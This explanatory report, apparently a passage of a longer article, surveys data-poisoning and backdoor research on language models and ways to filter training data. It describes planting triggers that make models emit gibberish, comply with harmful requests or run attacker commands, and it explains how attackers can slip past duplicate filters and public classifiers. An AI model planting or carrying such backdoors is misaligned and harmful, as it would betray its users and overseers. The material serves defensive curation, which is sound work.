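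The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July, would protect information sharing done only to reduce certain AI security risks. Companies relying on it would have to prove good faith. The listed risks include weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and threats from hostile states. Manipulated data and compromised training datasets count only if they create one of the other listed risks or serve China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The bill probably wouldn't cover sharing information about a private person who produces hate speech in bulk. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law was enough.

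Wrongful bans may be the more serious problem in practice. On the ride-hailing platform, linking accounts through shared signals gave a precision above 91%, meaning that reviewers confirmed and blocked over 91% of the flagged accounts. Up to 9% of the flags were therefore wrong, even at the peak of an attack, when fraudulent accounts were common. Bulk producers of harmful text are probably a tiny share of a language model's customers. Suppose that 100 of a million customers are abusers, and that a detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand honest customers. It would flag about 1,000 honest customers along with the 90 abusers, so only about 8% of the customers it flagged would be abusers.

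Some of those honest customers, such as developers who generate hate speech to train a classifier, would be doing exactly what the detector is built to flag. If one company bans such a person by mistake, they can go to a competitor, but not if the companies share a blacklist. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes that Anthropic publishes counts of the accounts it bans and the appeals it handles. A shared list would need an appeals process that could correct the record at every company using it.

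Detection reduces customers' privacy even when it is accurate. Account-level monitoring requires a company to analyse a customer's conversations together over weeks or months, and identity checks apply to everyone who signs up. If companies share this information, some of it reaches companies the customer never dealt with. Sharing details of accounts banned after human review seems reasonable if there is a time limit and a right of appeal. Pooling counts of refused requests from ordinary customers would catch more attackers, but it is much harder to justify for hate speech than for biological weapons.

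### Models that nobody serves

All of these measures require the attacker to reach the model through a company. Several of the models that Yan and colleagues used are small and open-weight, so a person can run one at home without an account that a company could close. Ministral 3B, an open-weight model small enough for an ordinary laptop, complied with 87.9% of the propaganda requests in InfoOps Bench, almost as many as the version nearly five times its size.

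## How much planted data changes a model, and what that demands of a filter

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can produce as much harmful text as they like, so people who assemble training sets need to know how much it takes to damage a model. A few hundred documents were enough in some experiments, but hundreds of thousands had only a weak effect in others.

### False medical articles

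In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 50,000 fake articles containing false medical advice, 5,000 on each of ten medical terms, for less than $100. The articles averaged 600 tokens (words or word fragments). They got past the model's refusals without systematic effort.

They then simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public pretraining dataset of 22 sources. By their count, seven of these, including Common Crawl and the code-sharing site GitHub, would include unchecked text from strangers if collected again today. Most mentions of medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed's research papers and abstracts, which the US National Library of Medicine regulates, but a significant share comes from Common Crawl.

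The team trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens and models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, replacing some of the text with fake articles. These made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text for six of the smaller models. Other runs used far less, and replacing 0.001% of tokens still made a model more likely to repeat medical errors. For the smaller models, 0.001% is 314,000 tokens, or about 520 articles, which would cost about a dollar at the team's prices. For the larger models, it is about 1,750 articles.

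The team had each model continue short openings about a medical concept, such as its risks or treatment, then read hundreds of passages from poisoned and clean models to judge the harm. This was slow, but it found damage that standard tests missed. The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on standard medical benchmarks such as MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams. This is probably because the benchmarks ask multiple-choice questions about all of medicine, while the poison concerned only a few terms. A developer who relied on the scores would have had no reason to hold back the poisoned model.

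The experiment probably overstates the danger in two ways. The team put the articles straight into the training batches, so the articles skipped the cleaning that removes most web text. The models also only continued text, without the assistant training that can weaken planted behaviour considerably. The team's proposed defence, checking a model's statements against a database of medical relationships, would apply even if poisoned articles got through the cleaning.

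### A fixed number of documents

Alber and colleagues measured poison as a percentage of the training text, as most earlier studies had. Souly and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the percentage mattered very little. If the percentage determined the effect, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more.

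The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. Each size got about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and the two smallest were also trained on half and double that amount. Three runs of every combination made 72 models. The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Gibberish is convenient because researchers can measure it during pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

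The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoors also appeared at about the same point in training across model sizes, after the models had seen the same number of poisoned documents.

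The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour was more dangerous. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, even when the number of ordinary examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. A formula fitted to the results implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. Other curves would fit nearly as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the number needed clearly changes little with the size of the set. The team also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the success rate above 80%, whether the set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

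The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In the GPT-3.5 experiments with 1,000 examples, 20 poisoned ones were enough at the highest learning rate tested, while the lowest required 90.

Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, so they did not show that one would reach users. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. About 100 corrective examples, in which the model answered German questions in English, cut the GPT-3.5 backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Ordinary safety training would probably also weaken a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, but it might not affect a behaviour that nobody thought to train against.

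### When 250 documents are not enough

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a harder test, in which the backdoor had to survive a full course of later training. The backdoor was meant to make a model run an attacker's command on the user's computer when a trigger appeared. The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then trained them on clean data as assistants that operate a computer. They gave each model 32 tries at every prompt and counted a success if any try produced the command.

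With 250 documents, the success rate was 0% at every model size, and with 2,500 it was at most 1.4%. When the poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, the success rate for the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.7% with an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, but only 10.5% with a rare string of symbols. When the same quantity of poison was written another way, again with the file path, the rate was only 3.2%. Quantity is therefore a poor guide to the effect of poison unless one also knows its content. As with the medical models, general tests did not reveal the problem, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on common benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%.

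These results don't show that the percentage matters after all. The documents were short, about 200 tokens each, against an average of 1,680 in the work of Souly and colleagues. So 2,500 of them hold roughly as much text as the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor, yet they achieved almost nothing. The more natural explanation is that running a command after several rounds of clean training is harder to plant than gibberish measured straight after pretraining. The runs with little poison can't separate the effect of number from that of percentage either. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and the largest model's results at a 0.1% share ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% between runs, so chance could account for much of the difference between models.

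The effect of planted text on a model's opinions also looks different when measured by the amount of planted text instead of its share. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with planted passages that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. The larger the planted share, the more often a model preferred the favoured name. But each model's training text grew in proportion to its size, at about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant more planted text for a larger model.

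| Model size | Planted share | Planted tokens (approx.) | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

Models that saw similar amounts of planted text shifted by similar amounts after pretraining, even though the planted text's share of the training data differed tenfold. This fits the idea that the amount matters more than the share, but it isn't a clean test because model size changes along with the share. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good answers, removed most of the effect in the larger models.

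### Attacks that do depend on the percentage

Experiments on hidden preferences give stronger evidence that the percentage of poisoned data matters, rather than the number of poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports that a model's hidden liking for an animal grew with the share of biased data. However, that experiment kept the total at 10,000 examples, so the number of biased examples rose with the share, and either could explain the result.

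General damage to a model's quality also grows with the poisoned share of its training data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned and clean models trained on equal amounts of text. They found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly follows a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are fitted constants. They prove that under smooth conditions a should be 2, so cutting the poisoned share tenfold would cut the damage a hundredfold. The measured values of a were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. If a were 1.5, the same cut would reduce the damage only about 32-fold. Because a changes with model size, a developer can't safely extrapolate from a small trial model to a large one.

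Competition between clean and poisoned text plausibly explains the difference. Training fits the parameters to all the examples at once, so when clean text also bears on the situation the attacker targets, the balance between the two should decide the outcome. This applies to attacks on a general preference or on the overall quality of the model's writing. A rare trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so adding more clean text does little to counteract it. This explanation fits the results on gibberish and hidden preferences, but it doesn't explain why clean data can also help an attack.

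Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that another copy of the model had written while instructed to answer in German. Every request for these lists contained the trigger, the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect. In training sets of 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

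Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. When every example combines the task with the trigger, training can't tell which of them the behaviour belongs to, and attaching it to the task takes a smaller change. Clean examples of the same task rule that out and leave the trigger. They express the strength of the planted behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

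Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned task. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attach the behaviour to the task (a) or to the trigger (c). With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 when mixed with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With only 500 poisoned examples, the strength can't exceed 0.25 however much clean data there is. The formula therefore predicts that both the number of poisoned examples and the mixture matter, but it can't explain why a large enough quantity of poison sometimes works without clean data.

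The experiments used two small models, and most had Michael as the only trigger. They still give curators a reason to be careful about testing a suspicious batch by fine-tuning a model on it alone. The model might seem normal, yet the batch could take effect when mixed into a larger set.

### What a filter has to achieve

A filter's performance depends on how it treats poisoned and clean documents, and on how many of each there are. Recall is the share of poisoned documents that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean documents that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are in fact poisoned. If p now stands for the poisoned share of the whole set,

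precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p))

Suppose a training set holds 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches about 238 poisoned documents and misses about 12. It also flags about 100,000 clean documents, so only about 1 in 420 flagged documents is poisoned, a precision of about 0.24%. A person checking every flagged document, at a minute each, would need about 1,670 hours.

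This matters less if nobody has to read the flagged documents. A developer could delete them all and lose 1% of the data, which many would accept for pretraining. The loss does more harm if it falls on one kind of text, such as news reports about hate crimes or honest discussions of drug side effects.

Precision matters a great deal even to someone who only wants to know whether a set is clean, because counting flags can't show that a set of 10 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones. A set of that size with no poison would also produce about 100,000 flags, and chance would move that total by about 315 in either direction, which is more than the 238 flags that the poison adds. The tester would also have to know the false positive rate very exactly, because an error of 0.01 percentage points shifts the expected total by 1,000.

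The same filter is much more useful on a fine-tuning set. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, it flags 95 of them along with 99 clean ones. Its precision is 49%, and one person could read all 194 flagged examples in an afternoon. The five poisoned examples it misses are well below the roughly 30 that the formula for Llama implies.

The recall a filter needs depends on how many documents the attacker planted. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 planted documents were not enough to create the backdoor. If a developer takes this as the limit, recall has to be high enough to leave at most 100 planted documents in the training data.

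| Poisoned documents before filtering | Recall needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 98% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% |

A limit of 100 is only a rough guide, since other behaviours may need fewer documents or many more. But the table shows why a filter that looks good against 250 documents may fail against a determined attacker. Writing the extra documents costs almost nothing at the prices Alber and colleagues paid, so the main obstacle is getting them into the data. Graf and colleagues estimated that 0.13% of web pages could carry a planted comment into the training set. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 documents, or only about 6,300 if they skipped pages without comment sections.

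A filter with 95% recall would probably have weakened the attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* a great deal without stopping it reliably, although the paper argues that filters need near-perfect recall because the poison is such a small part of the data. A 0.1% share meant about 500,000 poisoned documents, of which the filter would leave 25,000. In the tests with the rare trigger, 50,000 documents gave a success rate of 0.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 20.8% for the 1.7-billion one. Near-perfect recall would be more necessary against the gibberish backdoor if an attacker planted tens of thousands of documents.

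For attacks that depend on the percentage of poisoned data, the developer has to look at the poisoned share left after filtering. If 2,000 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, the same filter removes 1,900 of them and 30 clean ones, which reduces the poisoned share from 40% to about 3%. Adding clean data would reduce it further. But adding clean data does little against attacks that depend on the number of poisoned examples, and in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues it made the backdoor stronger.

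### Two filters in sequence

Adding a second filter can reduce the false alarms or catch more of the poison, depending on how a developer combines the two. Suppose the second filter also has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. The table shows the results of applying both filters to the same 10 million documents.

| Rule for removing a document | Poisoned documents missed | Clean documents removed | Precision |
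|---|---|---|---|
| One filter flags it | 12 | 100,000 | 0.24% |
| Both filters flag it | 24 | 1,000 | 18% |
| Either filter flags it | about 1 | 199,000 | 0.13% |

Requiring both filters to flag a document makes human review practical, because people would read only about 1,200 documents, but it doubles the number of poisoned documents missed. Removing anything that either filter flags leaves almost no poisoned documents but discards 2% of the data. A developer cleaning a pretraining set would usually prefer to remove anything either filter flags, while someone investigating who planted the text would want only the documents that both flag.

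Real filters rarely make independent mistakes. The chance that both miss a document is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses a document the first has missed. If two classifiers were trained on the same collection of hate speech, they will probably both miss politely worded hatred. If the second filter misses 80% of what the first missed, instead of 5%, about 10 poisoned documents remain under the "either" rule, nearly as many as with one filter. False alarms can also overlap, for example because both filters react to quoted slurs. If the second filter wrongly flags half of the clean documents that the first wrongly flagged, the "both" rule removes 50,000 clean documents instead of 1,000, and precision falls from 18% to 0.45%.

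The cleaning steps that Graf and colleagues tested are a real example of filters in sequence. As a detector of planted comments, they would have a recall of 94.5%, nearly as high as in the worked example, but a false positive rate of 92.8%. A developer who measured only how much poison the pipeline removed would have thought it worked very well.

An attacker can also deliberately cause several filters to miss the same documents. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers can run publicly released filters on their own text before posting it. Someone who can generate 50,000 articles for under $100 can discard the ones a public filter flags and post the rest. The filter's recall on the posted text is then close to zero, whatever it scored on a test set, and a second filter that uses the same features will probably miss much of that text too. A private filter is harder to beat this way, and so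 is a check on where a document came from, because rewording the document doesn't change its origin.

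## Checking where the text came from

Before judging a document's content, a curator can check which site published it and who could write there.

### Moderated and open collections

The Pile is a good place to start because its 22 parts come from very different sources. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues labelled seven parts vulnerable because strangers can add unchecked text to them, and labelled the other 15 stable.

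| Class | Parts of The Pile | What controls the text |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | PubMed Central, PubMed Abstracts | The US National Library of Medicine |
| Stable | NIH ExPorter | Expert review of grant applications |
| Stable | FreeLaw, EuroParl, USPTO Backgrounds | Legal bodies, the European Parliament, the US patent office |
| Stable | arXiv, PhilPapers | Moderators and a university |
| Stable | Gutenberg | Books published before 1919 |
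| Stable | Wikipedia | Volunteers who police each other's edits |
| Stable | Books3, BookCorpus2 | User votes on an invitation-only site; quality checks on self-published books |
| Stable | Ubuntu IRC, Enron Emails, DM Mathematics | Chat moderators; a closed company archive; a single research group |
| Vulnerable | Common Crawl, OpenWebText | Nothing for Common Crawl; Reddit votes for OpenWebText |
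| Vulnerable | GitHub | Nothing, since any user can upload files |
| Vulnerable | HackerNews, StackExchange | Nothing, since anyone can comment |
| Vulnerable | OpenSubtitles, YouTube Subtitles | Nothing that would catch false subtitles |

Amplyfi (2025), a market-intelligence company, reports in a summary of the study that 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile come from the vulnerable parts, where strangers can write. TechSpot puts the total at over 14 million references to the 60 medical topics studied, so roughly 3.8 million would be in those parts. The smallest attack that did measurable harm used about 1,750 articles.

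The two classes are less distinct than their names suggest. User votes were enough to put Books3 in the stable class but not OpenWebText, presumably because Books3 came from a site that strangers could not easily join. Wikipedia is in the stable class because of its reputation for policing edits, though Alber and colleagues accept that vandals' changes to less popular articles may survive. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, an American group that studies disinformation, has since found Wikipedia articles that cite the pro-Kremlin Pravda network as a source (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, 2025). Careful moderation also doesn't guarantee that a text is true. PubMed contains many honest papers that recommend treatments doctors have since abandoned.

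Attackers can also imitate a trusted source. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026), the news site t-online obtained secret documents from an organisation that works for the Kremlin and is building a fake German-language Wikipedia. The organisation had set up more than 200,000 article pages by May and planned to add 500 a month, so that platforms such as ChatGPT would draw on them. Curators who want Wikipedia's text should therefore download it directly from Wikipedia rather than collect pages that look like it.

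Sorting whole collections doesn't help much with a modern pretraining set. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and all of DCLM and FineWeb, two other large open datasets. Dropping Common Crawl would leave almost nothing, so developers have to sort within it, by site, by page and sometimes by part of a page.

Comments are the obvious part of a page to separate. Based on figures from Graf and colleagues, only about 2.4% of pages have comments that survive conversion to plain text (3.4% × 71.9%). Removing all comments would close that route to attackers and lose little text, although some of it would be useful discussion. Graf and colleagues also suggest milder measures: giving less weight to pages that accept comments without a login, or comparing two crawls of the same page and treating newly added comments as riskier. The comparison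 would also flag honest new comments, and it would miss anything an attacker planted before the earlier crawl.

Site owners could help. WordPress, a program for managing websites, runs 85.2% of the pages with comments. Graf and colleagues installed it on their own machines with its default settings, and it accepted automated comments without a login. Changing those defaults might protect a large share of the pages, though many owners have presumably tightened the settings already.

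### The Pravda network

Researchers could test these ideas on real propaganda from the Pravda network. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) describes about 150 sites in dozens of languages. The sites published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit. They republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers while appearing independent, and write nothing of their own.

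Counts of the Pravda network's output differ. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* gives 3.7 million articles as the total, not as one year's output, but it leaves out some of the Ukrainian sites. By either count, the network has published over 14,000 times as many documents as the 250 that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether this affected chatbots by asking ten of them about 15 false claims that the network had spread. In March 2025 it reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, refuted them in 48.22% and did not address them in 18.22%. These percentages fit a total of 450 answers, or three per chatbot for each claim. NewsGuard asked, for example, why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, though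 he had not. Chatbots are more likely to repeat a false claim when the question assumes it is true, so ordinary users probably saw the claims less often.

The test shows little about training data, because a chatbot can repeat a false article it has just found in a web search. Accounts of the report blurred the difference between retrieval and training. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states as fact that the network's text ends up in major chatbots' training data, but NewsGuard's own phrase, as Meduza (2025) quotes it, was "retrieved data".

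The citations also point to retrieval. Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* reports that chatbots cited the network's pages directly 56 times, and a chatbot that cites a specific page has most likely just fetched it. Where a chatbot repeated a claim without a citation, nobody can trace the claim to the network, because the same text had already appeared in the outlets the network copies.

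In 2026 tests by the German public broadcaster NDR, chatbots cited the network as a source for only two of 30 questions, the Czech site Volný reports. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%. NDR also analysed the network's German edition, which had published over 800,000 articles since June 2023. The edition seems to have slowed down, from an average of about 730 articles a day over three years to about 100 a day in June 2026.

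Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports a firmer answer from a much larger study. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence collected 31,739 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews to questions about elections in Latvia and Sweden. The answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence 4,531 times. Only 44 of those citations, about 1%, were to the Pravda network. The Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and the Russian online encyclopedia Ruwiki appeared far more often. When the questions were about Latvia, 34.6% of answers in Russian cited at least one hostile-state source, compared with 4% of answers in Latvian.

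In a test that Euronews (2026) reported in July, OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2 also cited an established outlet, the EU-sanctioned Russian r-FBI, to support false stories about Ukraine. Across the test, 52% of answers rejected or debunked the claims.

None of these tests examined a training set. A tester could check whether a model had learned the network's claims by switching off web search and asking again, or by searching an open dataset such as Dolma 3 for the network's web addresses. Crawlers have probably collected some of the articles, since the pages are public, but cleaning may have removed most of them. The main English portal holds 257,800 articles, about 7% of the DFRLab total, and a pipeline that keeps only English would discard much of the rest.

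This network is easy for a curator to filter out, because investigators already track its sites and blocking them removes almost no honest text. The blocklist needs regular updates, since the network opened 41 new domains between April and December 2022, about one a week. Established state outlets are harder to filter. A developer may want a model to know what the Russian foreign ministry announced, and blocking the ministry's site would not remove newspaper articles that quote it.

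Some activists who oppose AI now feed crawlers false text as a protest. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks site owners to pass such text on to AI crawlers. A blocklist of known propagandists would not catch this text, because it would come from ordinary sites, some of which have published honest writing for years. A site can also send crawlers a different page from the one people see. A curator can test for that by fetching a sample of pages again through an ordinary browser and comparing the two versions.

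### Detecting machine-written text

Even if a source looks acceptable, a curator might ask whether a person or a model wrote the text. Most detectors rely on models favouring predictable words. The simplest run a text through a language model and measure its perplexity, and low perplexity suggests a machine wrote it. DetectGPT also makes many small changes to the text and checks how they affect its probability. Changes to model-written text nearly always make it less probable, while changes to human writing can make it more or less probable. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. They tend to do best on text from models like those in their training examples, so they may miss text that an attacker has had another model paraphrase.

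A company can also watermark its model's output. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half, differently at each word, and the model leans towards the favoured half. Anyone with the key can count the favoured words. For a text of T words, of which g are favoured, the score is

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Human writing scores close to zero on average. Suppose a watermarked model picks a favoured word 70% of the time. In 200 words it picks about 140 favoured words and scores 5.7, far higher than chance would produce in a million human texts. If an unmarked model then rewrites half of the passage, the expected count falls to 120 and the score to 2.8, which about one human text in 430 would reach. If four models each write a quarter and only one of them has a watermark, the score is 1.4, which about one human text in 13 would reach.

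The watermark signal is weak in each text but grows stronger when texts are pooled. Sixteen such texts together, 3,200 words in all, would score 5.7 again. A curator is therefore more likely to detect the watermark by pooling everything from one contributor than by testing each item alone. This works only if the attacker uses at least one watermarked model, and someone running an open-weight model can choose one without a watermark.

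Detectors can also look for planted passages inside otherwise ordinary text. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) built one that searches for sudden jumps in perplexity over a few tokens. They tested it on clean fine-tuning examples, examples with a passage inserted at random, and examples where the attacker had blended the passage in more carefully.

| Width of the window | Clean examples flagged | Random insertions flagged | Blended insertions flagged |
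|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 13.6% | 87.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 tokens | 14.0% | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| 7 tokens | 4.8% | 40.8% | 11.6% |

The detector works fairly well against careless insertions, but it flags blended ones only a little over twice as often as clean text, so a flag is weak evidence. With the three-token window, Liang and colleagues report 86.5% precision for random insertions, but half of their test examples were poisoned. At the 2% poisoning rate they used when training their models, the precision would be about 12%.

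Even a perfect detector of machine authorship would not find poison by itself. If 24% of 10 million crawlable pages were AI text, the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated, the detector would flag 2.4 million pages. If all 250 poisoned pages among the 10 million were machine-written, only one in 9,600 flagged pages would be poisoned. Developers also deliberately add synthetic text at nearly every stage of training because it improves reasoning and instruction-following. The detector would miss poison that people wrote, such as the passages by Graf and colleagues, and perhaps much of what the Pravda network copies from human authors.

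Signs of machine authorship are more informative in data that people were supposed to write. If a company pays people to write examples and only one contributor's work looks machine-written, somebody should read that work. The contributor most likely wanted to save time, but the company still isn't getting the human-written examples it paid for.

### Near-duplicates and clusters

Someone who plants hundreds of documents for one purpose may leave a trace in how much they resemble each other. Developers already remove repeated text from pretraining data, mostly by comparing short runs of words. A program lists every run of five consecutive words in each document and computes the share that two documents have in common:

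J = (runs found in both documents) / (runs found in either)

Checking every pair among 10 million documents would take about 50 trillion comparisons, so programs use a shortcut called MinHash. It gives every run a random number and keeps only the smallest number in each document. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability J. Repeating this with 100 different numberings gives each document a signature of 100 numbers. The program divides the signature into 20 groups of five and compares two documents only if they match on all five numbers in at least one group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰.

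This works very well on copies but very badly on paraphrases. The table assumes that an attacker copies a long document and changes words at regular intervals.

| Words changed | J | Chance that the program compares the two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.82 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 1 in 7 | 0.17 | 0.3% |

Each changed word breaks five runs, so changing one word in ten destroys half of them. A model that rewrites a paragraph changes far more than one word in ten. An attacker who uses several models, or asks one model for many versions, will get past this kind of search with no extra effort.

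Planted comments can escape a duplicate filter even without rewording. When Graf and colleagues added one to their cleaning steps, the number of surviving pages with planted comments did not change. The filter compares whole documents, and the comments averaged 37.5 words, so two unrelated 500-word pages with the same comment would have a J of about 0.03.

Comparing passages would catch identical comments, and would also have caught the poison in Graf and colleagues' training experiments. They drew on 40 short passages for each experiment, so the 2.8 million planted tokens in one of the larger runs must have repeated each passage about 1,400 times. These experiments don't show whether thousands of differently worded passages, which are easy to generate in bulk, would shift a model's preferences as much. A passage search would also flag a lot of harmless repetition, including cookie notices,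 licences and famous quotations.

Removing duplicates can also destroy evidence of origin. The Pravda network posts the same article on many sites, and a program that keeps only one copy may keep one from an address that isn't on the blocklist. If a curator applies the blocklist afterwards, the article stays in. The curator should apply the blocklist first, or keep a list of every address where each text appeared.

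Embeddings catch rewording better because they represent meaning more than wording. A program converts each text into an embedding, groups the embeddings into clusters, and closely compares only texts in the same cluster. With 10 million documents and 10,000 clusters of equal size, the grouping and comparing together take about 100 billion comparisons, 500 times fewer than comparing every pair. The method can miss near-copies that fall into different clusters.

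Mixing models should therefore weaken clustering less than it weakens a search for shared words, since two models that write up the same false claim still write about the same subject. This is an inference, and PoisonSwarm doesn't test it. The paper's diversity score was about the same as that of human posts, but it didn't measure diversity separately among posts on one subject.

A dense cluster isn't suspicious by itself, because any major news story produces thousands of similar articles. Embeddings can also place a true statement next to its opposite, because the two share nearly all their words. When Alber and colleagues matched medical statements against a database, their embedding models tended to pair a statement that a drug does not treat a condition with the entry that it may. Clustering can group articles about a drug, but it may not separate the false ones from the honest ones.

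An attacker who varies the wording still has to keep something constant, such as a trigger phrase, a false claim about one drug or a preference for one company, because the model can only learn a behaviour that the examples have in common. A curator can look for rare phrases that turn up in many unrelated documents, though this fails when the trigger is a broad topic or a style. The curator can also check the sources, since two hundred similar comments from new accounts on unrelated sites are more suspicious than two hundred similar newspaper articles from the same week, which are probably news.

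### Poison passed on through synthetic data

The source of synthetic data is the model that wrote it, and that model may itself have learned from poisoned text. Liang and colleagues measured how much of the poison such a model passes on. They trained Llama 3 8B on sets of a few thousand examples, 2% of them poisoned. They then gave the resulting models ordinary queries that the attacker had not chosen and counted the answers that contained the planted content.

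The attacks often worked on the poisoned models, with success rates of up to 100%, but the planted content hardly ever appeared in the synthetic answers. Liang and colleagues put the share at under 0.1%, but their detailed results show this for only 12 of the 21 combinations of attack and goal they tried. The highest share was 1.1%, for a false mathematical fact.

They attribute this to the queries, because poison that makes a model praise Donald Trump is unlikely to appear in its output unless somebody asks about him. They checked 4.3 million queries from three public datasets, and at most 0.24% were related to the poisoned subjects. They reason that an attacker couldn't raise that share even by poisoning 40% of the original training set, because the developer of the next model chooses the queries.

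The reassurance applies best to general-purpose synthetic data. If a developer uses a poisoned model to write medical questions and answers, far more of the queries will be about the poisoned drug. Even at 0.1% poison, a set of a million synthetic items contains 1,000 poisoned ones, and about 30 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in the Llama fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues. The comparison is rough, because an answer that has lost its trigger may not plant the backdoor. Counting visible poison also misses the kind of transfer that Clarke and colleagues found, where a habit of answering in German passed through lists of numbers.

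Liang and colleagues warn that attackers can get poison into a much larger share of the synthetic data by designing it to spread. If a model later turns out to be poisoned, a developer who recorded which model wrote each item, and the prompt it was answering, can at least find and remove the affected items.

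## Screening for harmful content with classifiers

Checking a text's source doesn't help when the text comes from an ordinary website or a contributor with a clean record. A curator then has to judge the text itself, but a set of millions of documents is too large for people to read. A content classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to be harmful, usually from 0 to 1. The curator removes or reviews every text that scores above a chosen threshold.

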